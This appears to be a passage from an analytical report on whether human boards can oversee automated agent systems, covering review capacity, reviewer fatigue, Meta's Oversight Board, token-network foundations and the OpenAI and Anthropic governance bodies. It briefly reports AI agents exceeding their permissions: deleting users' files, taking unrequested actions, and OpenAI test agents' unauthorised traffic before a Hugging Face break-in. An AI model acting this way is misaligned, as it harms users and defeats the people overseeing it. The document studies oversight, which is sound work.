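| 300 | 150 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4.8 |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 1.6 |

In 80 minutes, directors can read a short impact assessment and question whoever prepared it, but a director with 1.6 minutes, reading at an ordinary speed, gets through about 400 words and has no time to discuss them.

The assumption that r stays constant may be optimistic. If most matters are disputes between agents, their number could grow with the number of pairs of agents, and 3,000 agents form about 2,500 times as many pairs as 60 do. But the designers partly control r. Ruan's proposal to send routine amendments to lower committees would reduce it.

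Appointing more directors doesn't help if all of them must hear every case, because C counts the hours in which the board sits together. Nine directors who each give 40 hours still produce only 40 hours of hearings, and the hearings will probably go more slowly because more people want to speak. Splitting the board into panels raises C, but to get back to 80 minutes per matter with 3,000 agents, the board would need fifty panels, or 150 people if each panel has three members. Three-member panels will sometimes contradict each other, so another body has to reconcile their rulings. That body then has the final say, and its hours are also limited.

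Delays become serious before the board's hours run out. Suppose matters take an hour each on average, so the board can hear 40 a month. If matters arrive at random and vary widely in length, queueing theory gives the average wait as ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average time a matter occupies the board (here a fortieth of a month), where ρ is the share of capacity in use.

| Governance agents | Share of capacity in use | Average wait for a hearing |
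|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75% | 2 days |
| 72 | 90% | 7 days |
| 76 | 95% | 14 days |
| 79 | 98.75% | 59 days |

Increasing the number of agents from the original 60 to 79 lengthens the wait from two days to two months. With 80 agents, the queue never reaches a stable length. This happens because the board can't save unused hours from a quiet week for a busy one. If every matter took exactly an hour, the waits would be half as long but would grow by the same proportion.

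### What people do when there is too much to check

A board that lets its queue grow is at least honest about falling behind, but a fraud may continue while an amendment waits. The board could instead spend less effort on each decision, as people who supervise AI agents already do.

Software developers often have to approve an agent's actions one by one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and finds that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Because these are all reports of accidents, they don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage. But they are evidence that an approval doesn't always mean someone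 reviewed the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, finds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A board's 99% approval rate could have the same causes.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that asking people less often isn't enough to solve this problem. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group reviewed each action, another had an AI model do the reviewing, and the third set standing rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

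The people with standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. Yet they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they tended to approve the agent's requests. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, 133 had a person's approval. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why fewer prompts coincided with weaker protection. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk.

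Time seems to matter when a fault is hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with basic or better Python skills to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. On some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, and the researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code, so the difference exaggerates the benefit of looking for longer. But even when participants missed the defect, they spent more than three times the 1.6 minutes that the board would have, and they were checking a single function each time.

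The participants were often confident when they had failed, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts. Their vigilance also faded quickly. They caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The second result comes from six people, so the true drop may be much smaller. If it holds for directors, a board would be more vigilant after a scandal, but only briefly.

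Overloaded reviewers can also adopt the machine's recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Both conditions are likely on a board of AI scientists with a long agenda.

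The bias varies between groups, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with West Point cadets on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of the relevant cases, and cadets in 3.9%. Training might explain the difference, or West Point might select people who are harder to sway. The measure also leaves out failures to notice a problem that the AI never mentioned, which is the danger with a report that lists no problems. Time pressure reliably limits how much people can read, but its effect on their deference to machines is less certain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes the earlier evidence as mixed and possibly dependent on the task.

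People can be valuable even when they catch few errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three X-ray experiments in which one person worked with a team of AI agents and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. One error the person caught was a drift in the measurements towards the wrong kind of crystal structure, which led the agents to find a bias in how they were collecting data. The agents were better at tracing faults through code and logs, but the person noticed that the results made no physical sense. A board might notice similar problems if it had time to look at results as a whole.

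An overloaded board should probably examine only the matters that have been flagged for it. Suppose 15 of the 1,500 monthly matters are harmful and the board has time to examine 30 properly. If it picks them at random, it will find a harmful one about once every three months. If a governance agent picks the 30 and includes 12 of the harmful ones, the board will see forty times as many. But no human will look at the other three, and the agent will now decide what the board examines.

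*Minimal Oversight* (2026) proposes a more formal version, in which reviewers go wherever the estimated gain from review is largest. The estimates depend on records of outcomes before and after correction. If tired reviewers supply those records, an agent whose errors they overlook will seem to need little review.

### Earlier evidence about busy overseers

Company boards had this problem long before AI. In *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2006), the economists Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Large American companies with busy boards were less profitable, had lower market values relative to their book values, and were less likely to replace the chief executive when the company did badly. Independent but busy boards were no more likely to do so than boards dominated by insiders.

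Share-price changes are better evidence than the correlations alone, since companies with busy directors could differ in other ways. A company's shares tended to rise when a busy outside director left, and to fall when one of its directors became busy by joining another board. Later work by Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Anahit Mkrtchyan found that busy directors can benefit newly listed companies, which need experienced advice more than close monitoring. But a final authority's job is mostly monitoring, and NetX would draw its members from Foundation staff who already have other work.

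In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight expected of them, and that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green also ran an experiment with Yiling Chen, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises. People who saw an algorithm's risk score while judging pretrial cases showed wider racial disparities in some conditions. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to submit that justification to democratic review.

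That is a strong case against putting a person behind every automated decision, but a weaker one against a board that sets general rules, which resembles Green's own proposal. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between real-time overseers, who stop individual outputs, and systemic overseers, who study patterns over days or weeks and then change the system. Ruan's board has both kinds of duties, but only the real-time ones necessarily grow with the number of decisions.

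### 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions

The closest existing case of a human board above a largely automated system is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review what people may post on its platforms. Software makes most of the initial moderation decisions, and Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was starting to use more advanced AI for enforcement. The board, which Meta funds through a trust, started work in 2020 with academics, media veterans and civil society figures among its members.

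The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023. The board issued 65 decisions, roughly one for every 8,600 appeals. It issued 32 standard decisions, 2 expedited decisions, and 31 summary decisions, a shorter form used when Meta reverses itself after the board draws attention to a post.

No realistic number of members could hear all the appeals. Twenty people working full-time for 48 weeks would have about four minutes for each appeal if they read alone, and about 50 seconds if they sat in panels of five, the size the board uses. The board instead examines selected cases in depth, and its rules allow up to 90 days for a standard case. Members look for cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise questions about Meta's policies. In 2024, a year of many elections, they favoured cases on voter fraud,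 misinformation and political satire. Meta can also refer cases, and it referred eight that year.

A ruling binds Meta only on the post in question, though the board's charter also commits the company to consider whether it can apply the ruling to identical posts in a similar context. The board can only recommend broader changes, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may reject.

Some of these recommendations have had large effects. In its first policy advisory opinion, the board recommended giving users a way to avoid penalties for minor first offences. Meta introduced an educational exercise for this purpose in early 2025. Over three months, nearly 3 million people started it and more than 80% finished, so one recommendation spared over 2 million people a penalty. But the board had published the opinion in February 2022, almost three years before the exercise appeared.

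Another opinion concerned the Arabic word "shaheed" (loosely, "martyr"), which had caused more removals than any other single word. The board's data team found that after Meta relaxed its ban, the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. The comparison has no control group, and news from the Middle East could easily have changed how often people used the word.

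The Oversight Board had made 317 recommendations by the time of its report. It says that 74% of them have been implemented, are in progress, or are described by Meta as things it already does. Published information confirmed full implementation of only 60 and partial implementation of 47, about a third of the total. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

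In September 2026, the board ruled that Facebook must take down deepfakes in two cases, one about a councillor in Scotland and the other about a Muslim campaigner, and added nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The second case is number 43 in the 2026 series in the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, so the board is still dealing with dozens of cases a year.

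Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) describes the opposite approach, in which the centre reviews disputes between users and platforms one by one. It received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and more than doubled its review team in recent months. Where it could examine the content, it overturned roughly three-quarters of the platforms' decisions. This suggests that many of the appeals Meta's board never hears would succeed, although people who complain probably have better cases than average and the centre covers several platforms.

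### Can a few decisions steer millions?

*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for doubt, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs at least as wide a range of responses as the disturbances it must counter. A board that makes 65 decisions a year seems to fall far short of that range on its own, but a single rule can tell software how to treat millions of different posts, as the educational exercise did. The law then applies to the board and its software together, and the remaining question is whether the software applies the rule as the board intended.

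Meta's record on that is uneven. The board published a white paper on elections in 2024 and chose many cases on that theme. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the board was still criticising Meta for inconsistency and for a series of errors involving political accounts in the United States and Brazil. NetX could do better because its software would enforce an amended rule everywhere at once, though it would spread a mistaken rule just as fast. Ruan adds a Precedent Registry, a governance agent that indexes past rulings so that later panels can find them. This should reduce repeat disputes if the registry retrieves the right precedents.

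Choosing cases well is also difficult, because a small random sample is good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. The size of the system hardly matters. If 5% of decisions were wrong, 65 picked at random would include at least one error about 96% of the time, whether the system made a million decisions or a billion. If one in a thousand were wrong, the chance would drop to about 6%. Meta's board doesn't choose at random, which helps it find important questions but means that the share of decisions it overturns can't be used to estimate Meta's error rate. A board could easily review both chosen and random cases by reserving some of its hours for the random ones.

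Selection can also leave out whole classes of decision. According to Turner, the Oversight Board first reviewed how Meta disables accounts in a case it took up around the end of 2025, about five years after the board began work. On 2 December 2026, the board announced another case, about an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name, in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

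A few decisions can therefore guide millions of others when the cases are similar, someone checks that the rule is working, and the errors made before it is corrected are tolerable. Content moderation mostly meets the last condition, since Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed. A payment system often can't recover money it has sent, and correcting the rule three years later wouldn't repay the people who lost it.

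### Two months to recognise a warning

The workload formula counts only matters that someone has identified as worth sending to the board. OpenAI's test agents showed signs of doing things they shouldn't before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

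These specialists had direct access to the systems and didn't have to wait for a board meeting. A board that relied on them for information would presumably have found out later. In the example with 3,000 governance agents, another 3,000 matters would have reached the board during those two months. This is one incident, and hindsight makes the May traffic look more significant than it probably did at the time. Still, more board hours would not have solved the lag, because nobody yet knew there was a decision to make.

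*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), examines failures including "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene". Automatic freezes, like the one in Ruan's settlement example, can give people time to intervene when an agent departs from a pattern that the software tracks. They are less useful when the early signs are ambiguous, as they were in May. Somebody then needs time to investigate an oddity that may turn out to be nothing, which is partly why Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish how long their checks take. Precedent is little help with such a signal, because the board can't have ruled on a kind of failure that nobody has recognised.

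## How the sponsor's interests enter the board's decisions

Suppose a proposal would raise the tax on sales between different companies' agents. The directors understand it and have ample time to discuss it. The extra revenue would pay for shared infrastructure, but some smaller firms would probably leave, and the case is close. However, every director works for the NetX Foundation, and the vote would affect the Foundation's finances. Ruan calls this incentive misalignment and acknowledges that it follows from filling the board with the Foundation's principals.

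A sponsor, the organisation that builds, funds or owns the system, influences the board most directly through who sits on it, and rarely needs to tell a director how to vote. At NetX a seat seems to come with a job at the Foundation, which could probably remove an awkward member by ending her employment, without anyone voting on her seat. Her salary matters even if it stays the same however she votes, because her decisions can shrink the budget it comes from.

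Paying directors in tokens links their wealth to their rulings more closely than a salary does. Blockchain projects often pay staff partly in tokens, and if NetX pays its directors this way, they gain from any decision that raises the token's price. Participants must lock up tokens to be admitted, and the design aims to destroy more tokens than it issues. Both tend to support the price, although Ruan says the NetX token is an accounting unit for obligations and "not a store of speculative value".

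The sponsor can also limit what the board can find out. Ruan writes of NetX's token-holder organisation that "a governing body without resources cannot govern", and the same is true of the board. If the Foundation pays the board's analysts, directors may be unable to get an independent forecast of the new tax.

Shared careers and friendships can influence directors' decisions without anyone intending it. Hwang and Kim found signs of this in executive bonuses, even where directors only shared a background with the chief executive. NetX's directors would rule on the plans of people they work with every day and might hope to work with again.

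The board has a say over its own mandate. A term limit for directors would presumably go into the charter, and the board ratifies charter changes, so the directors would be voting on whether to give up their own seats.

### Decisions that affect the Foundation's finances

In Ruan's design, the token holders' organisation, not the board, runs the treasury, managing token issuance and a fund for shared infrastructure. Most financial questions can still reach the board through its other powers.

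| Decision | How it could reach the board | What the Foundation could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction taxes | An amendment raises the tax on trade between companies' agents | Revenue for a treasury that pays development teams, possibly including its own |
| Network fees | An amendment changes the charge for recording contracts, rulings and amendments | More demand for tokens, some of it from the board's own rulings |
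| Token issuance | An amendment changes how many new tokens appear or who receives them | New tokens if it is a recipient, or less dilution if it is not |
| Penalties | A company appeals against the loss of its deposit | Scarcer tokens if the system destroys the deposit, or leniency for its own agents |
| Admission of rivals | A competitor appeals against its exclusion | Less competition if the rival stays out, or another buyer of tokens if it joins |
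| Auditing | Somebody proposes to retire the agent that audits the treasury | Less scrutiny of its spending |

These conflicts are stronger the more tokens the Foundation and its directors own. If the Foundation held 10% of the tokens and its directors rejected an appeal, causing a $1 million deposit to be destroyed, the Foundation's holdings would be worth about $100,000 more, assuming the total value of all tokens stayed the same.

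Ruan plans for conflicts of this kind at lower levels of the system, where one governance agent would check whether the committees that assemble new agent enterprises favour their own affiliates. The current framework has no comparable outside check on the board.

### One vote or nearly all of them

Suppose the board has nine directors, and one of them owns shares in a company that is appealing against a penalty. She can declare her interest and leave the room, and the eight directors without that interest will decide. But all nine work for the organisation that stands to benefit from the transaction tax, so if they all withdrew when the board considered the tax, nobody would be left to decide.

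Some decisions, such as whether to release the Brazilian trader's €340,000 payment, have no obvious bearing on the Foundation's finances. But a large share of the board's work involves rulings that could make the network more or less attractive to paying customers, and these could affect the token's price.

A conflict of interest that affects many votes is also hard to detect, because it needs to change only the close ones. In 100 decisions where the arguments are evenly balanced, impartial directors would favour the Foundation about 50 times. Directors who lean slightly its way might favour it 60 times, and could give respectable reasons each time. Chance alone would produce 60 or more only about 3% of the time, so an outsider with the full record would have grounds for suspicion. But if there had been only 20 such decisions, with 12 in the Foundation's favour, chance would produce 12 or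 more 25% of the time. The outsider would also have to establish which decisions were close, probably by relying on the board's own account of its reasons.

### How the law treats conflicted decisions

The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the interests of those they serve ahead of their own. According to *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), when a fiduciary serves several groups, loyalty can include a duty of impartiality, which forbids undue self-interest and favouritism towards one group. Company directors may still lawfully make a decision that helps one class of shareholders more than another, so a tax that fell mainly on small firms would not be disloyal for that reason alone.

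Delaware courts stop deferring to directors when most of the board has a stake in the outcome. Unless an exception applies, the directors must then prove "entire fairness", which covers both how they reached the deal and its price. In the leading case, *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, in which they concluded that paying up to $24 a share would be a good investment. UOP's outside directors never saw the study, and Signal paid $21. The Delaware Supreme Court found that the process had not been fair, and held that people who serve two companies owe undiluted loyalty to both.

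Directors can avoid this test by having disinterested directors or shareholders approve the decision. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, as rewritten in 2025, generally protects a decision in which some directors have an interest if disinterested directors approve it in good faith, knowing the material facts. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve it. An informed, uncoerced vote of disinterested shareholders can also protect the decision.

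A board made up entirely of Foundation principals couldn't form an independent committee to vote on the Foundation's revenue. If Delaware's rules applied, the directors would need a vote of outsiders or would have to prove that the tax on agents' transactions was fair. That would be difficult to prove because there is no market price to compare the tax with.

Delaware's rules may well not apply, because many token networks use foundations in places such as the Cayman Islands or Switzerland. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply for the Ethereum blockchain, has a Cayman foundation. Its first governance proposal, Lemma Ltd's *AIP-1*, makes the foundation's directors responsible for ensuring that token holders' decisions don't compromise the directors' "fiduciary duties owed to The Arbitrum Foundation". A director with that duty may be right to favour the foundation over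 the network's users. NetX's directors would have divided duties if they owed loyalty to the Foundation as its officers and to participants as members of the board.

It is also uncertain who could sue. Shareholders usually bring these claims in company law, but the Arbitrum Foundation has no shareholders. Its governing documents give powers to token holders instead, subject to Cayman law, and another foundation's documents might not. ADGM, a financial free zone in Abu Dhabi, publishes a model charter for blockchain foundations that includes a section on council members' conflicts of interest. That section applies only if a foundation's founder adopts it, and the founder is often the party with the conflict.

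### Arbitrum's first vote

In March 2023 Offchain Labs, the company that developed Arbitrum, handed control of the network to the holders of a new token, ARB. A week before users received their tokens, Lemma, a contractor for the new Arbitrum Foundation, posted AIP-1 on the governance forum. The proposal bundled the network's constitution, the Foundation's formation and directors, an emergency council, and an allocation of 750 million ARB (7.5% of all tokens) to the Foundation. The Block's *Arbitrum to break up $1 billion proposal after backlash* (2023) valued this allocation at around $1 billion. The Foundation could use it for "Special Grants" without a full vote, which Lemma justified partly as a way to reduce voter fatigue.

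Holders objected to the amount, the bundling and the lack of detail. One was willing to repay the $3.5 million in setup costs but wanted the rest released over 10 to 20 years, with a right to stop the payments. Another disliked giving three directors complete control of the money. The governance firm StableLab asked what would happen if holders voted no. Blockworks Research pointed out in the *AIP-1* thread that the Foundation's documents had allocated about 4.28 billion ARB to the holders' treasury, but the proposal left it only 3.53 billion.

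Dan Smith then wrote in the *AIP-1* thread, on behalf of Blockworks Research, that the tokens had already moved. Lemma had said that a wallet for the Foundation "will be created". Smith found that this wallet had received its 750 million ARB 15 days earlier and had since sent 50.5 million to three other wallets. Those wallets had sent millions on to others that dealt with commercial exchanges.

The Arbitrum Foundation replied that AIP-1 was a "ratification" of decisions it had already made, and apologised for not making this clear. Its *Transparency report* says that it had lent 40 million tokens (0.4% of the supply) and sold 10 million (0.1%). The intended uses included legal costs, contractors and the directors' own fees.

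The Foundation was right that somebody has to choose the first directors and voting thresholds before there are any voters, but this doesn't explain why it needed the other 700 million tokens before the vote. It also argued that 7.5% was modest beside the 12.5% that went to Solana's foundation and the 9.26% that went to Avalanche's. These figures show that the allocation was normal, but they are weaker evidence that it was fair, because the founders of those networks presumably had a similar conflict when they set their own foundations' shares.

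Voting ended on 3 April with more than 76% of votes against, DL News reported. The Foundation then split the package and proposed new terms. Its *AIP-1.1* locked the remaining 700 million tokens in a contract that would release them over four years and that holders could adjust. It also set a first-year operating budget of $36 million and promised regular reports. *AIP-1.2* removed "Special Grants" from the bylaws and stated that holders could replace the directors and require the Foundation to take certain actions.

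The Foundation kept the tokens. A rival proposal to return the 700 million failed that month, with 84% of votes against and 15% in favour, according to The Block's *Arbitrum proposal to return 700 million ARB fails by overwhelming majority* (2023). An account in the name of Blockworks Research was among the large voters against it, which suggests that some of the Foundation's sharpest critics objected more to how it had taken the tokens than to its having them. But holders voted with only about 141 million tokens, roughly an eighth of the number individual users had received.

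The new terms also left the Foundation with a lot of discretion. At the mid-April price of about $1.66, the 175 million tokens released each year were worth about $290 million, around eight times the operating budget. The Foundation could use the rest for partnerships and growth unless token holders intervened. It did return to the voters when it wanted more, and the *Arbitrum Token Flow Report* (2025) records that a vote in October 2024 gave it another 250 million ARB.

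None of the Foundation's three original directors came from Offchain Labs. Two specialized in governing Cayman companies, and the third was an investor who advised companies on strategy. So the Foundation spent tokens before the vote under directors who were nominally outsiders, although token holders hadn't chosen them and the package being voted on included their own appointment. NetX's directors would start out less independent than these three.

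The holders were rescued because Smith could trace the tokens on a public ledger and because their vote had real power. A suspicious transfer would be just as visible on NetX's ledger, but the ledger would be much less useful for exposing a penalty that the board upheld for the wrong reason, because it doesn't record the board's motives. Arbitrum's holders can also remove directors, and under the Arbitrum Foundation's published constitution for the network, any change to the Foundation's bylaws needs the holders' approval. The Foundation's directors can't extend their own mandate the way NetX's might.

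Even these powers have not kept insiders out of oversight. Token holders appoint three people a year to the committee that oversees the Arbitrum OpCo Foundation, a newer body that manages operations with the holders' money. Blockworks' *Arbitrum (ARB) Token Transparency Filing* (2026) lists five committee members, including Offchain Labs' chief strategy officer and someone who works for the Arbitrum Foundation. The holders may well have wanted people who knew the system.

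### The case for insiders

Duchin and colleagues' results suggest that outsiders can do harm when they don't understand what they oversee. A scientist who designed the charter's enforcement software may notice that a harmless-looking amendment disables part of it. She may also care enough about the project to read the whole assessment.

The Arbitrum Foundation also argued for speed and secrecy. Large companies often refuse to negotiate in public, and the foundation pointed out that outsiders learned of Polygon's partnerships with Nike and Starbucks, and Optimism's with Coinbase, only after the parties had agreed. This is a good reason to let a foundation's executives make deals, but it has little to do with a final authority that rules on amendments and appeals. Automatic freezes deal with emergencies, and Ruan already allows hours or days for human decisions, so giving an outsider a few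 more days to read the papers would rarely matter much.

A stronger argument is financial. A sponsor that owns a large part of the network loses heavily if the network fails, so it may protect the system's long-term health better than an outsider with nothing at stake. This depends on the size of its share. If a new tax would bring the Foundation $10 million but drive away enough business to cut the total value of all tokens by $40 million, a Foundation with 10% of the tokens would lose $4 million on its holdings and come out $6 million ahead. With 40%, it would lose $16 million and have good reason to oppose the tax. In general, a sponsor with a share s of the tokens gains by taking an amount X whenever X is greater than s × D, where D is the damage to their total value. With a 7.5% share, like the Arbitrum Foundation's original allocation, a sponsor would profit from taking $10 million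 unless the damage reached about $133 million.

The sponsor must also still own the tokens when the damage appears. A lockup like Arbitrum's helps, but less so as the tokens unlock, and the last of Arbitrum's unlock in April 2027. Directors who can sell their own tokens sooner have a shorter horizon than the Foundation does.

The argument fails when harm to users doesn't lower the token price. Keeping out a cheaper competitor might make NetX tokens more valuable while customers pay more, and a sponsor with a larger stake would then have a stronger reason to do it. Customers who can easily move to another network limit this, because their leaving would hurt the sponsor too. But a company that has built its payment system around NetX, and whose agents have reputations and deposits there, may tolerate a lot of harm before it leaves.

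## What happened to the boards above OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body above management that is supposed to put the public interest ahead of profit. These bodies have an easier job than a board above sixty governance agents would, because people still run both companies. Directors can question a chief executive in ordinary language, and they know roughly what a chief executive can do. The record of these bodies is therefore weak evidence about whether a board could understand an automated system. It is better evidence about independence and power, because the directors had the legal right to overrule a very valuable company, and OpenAI's directors once used it.

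### Four days in November 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money than donors would give, and left the nonprofit's board in control. The company's charter states that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in Lévesque 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). Investors' returns were capped. Few company directors have had as much freedom as the nonprofit's, since investors could not elect or remove them and they could dismiss the chief executive whenever they chose.

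On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two directors were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the president. The four said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but they gave the public no examples.

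In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Former directors also testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

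Much of the board's evidence came from two executives. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman, and that most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Three days after the dismissal, both signed a staff letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman and resign, which left the outside directors without the support of their main witnesses.

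Gioino reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and it was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. The employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Although no court or shareholder vote had overturned the directors' decision to remove Altman, he returned after four days and most of those directors left.

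The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, and his conduct did not require his removal. The summary also criticised the old board for moving quickly, without warning important partners or letting Altman respond. OpenAI never published the full review, and the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the reversal, so its judgment of Altman deserves some caution.

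The criticism of the process is harder to dismiss. The directors might have held on longer if they had lined up a lasting successor and prepared Microsoft. Toner answered that Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had heard of the plan. Both points seem tactically right to me. If so, the board was in a poor position, because it needed allies inside the company but would have alerted Altman by looking for them.

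### A foundation with a quarter of the shares

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

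This last power gives the committee a more proportionate remedy than dismissing the chief executive, as the board did in 2023, and staff are less likely to revolt over it. But the committee has to know when to object. Normally, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and Altman or a designated alternate decides whether it is safe enough to release. A halt on releases also wouldn't have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agent. The committee's wider power over safety procedures could have helped, but only if somebody had told the committee what was wrong with the tests.

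The Foundation's independence from the company is weaker than its legal powers. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, counts 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee. The agreement gave the Foundation a year to add a second director from outside the company's board, and it appointed Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

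If Kolter and Christiano wanted the Foundation to replace the company's board, they would need four more votes, assuming a simple majority is enough. All four would have to come from directors who also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but says of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

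Some directors also have personal financial interests. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. Recusal can deal with a conflict like that, but it can't resolve the conflict that arises when nine of the 11 directors have duties to the company the Foundation is meant to control.

The Foundation itself has a large financial stake in OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year. If halting a model lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.4 billion on its shares alone, about 34 times its grants for 2025.

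No director could personally keep that money. But a director who expects the Foundation's grants to do enormous good has a respectable reason to protect the share price, and outsiders may find that motive harder to spot than greed. Like a sponsor's tokens, the Foundation's stake gives it a strong motive to prevent an accident that would ruin OpenAI, but little motive to prevent harms that would fall on other people.

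### Who chooses Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders decided this was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors balance profit against the public interest but makes them accountable only to stockholders. The trust is supposed to supply the missing accountability when a decision could have consequences "far beyond Anthropic".

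Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the intended members of the company's trust as "financially disinterested trustees". The trust holds a special share that has no claim on profits but lets it elect and remove most of the directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), this currently covers four of the seven seats, though one of those four needs an additional approval.

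The trust has five seats for trustees. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four trustees serving in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

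Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. They choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Nasdaq normally expects companies to keep executives off such committees, but it exempts a "controlled company". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because the independent trust controls its board.

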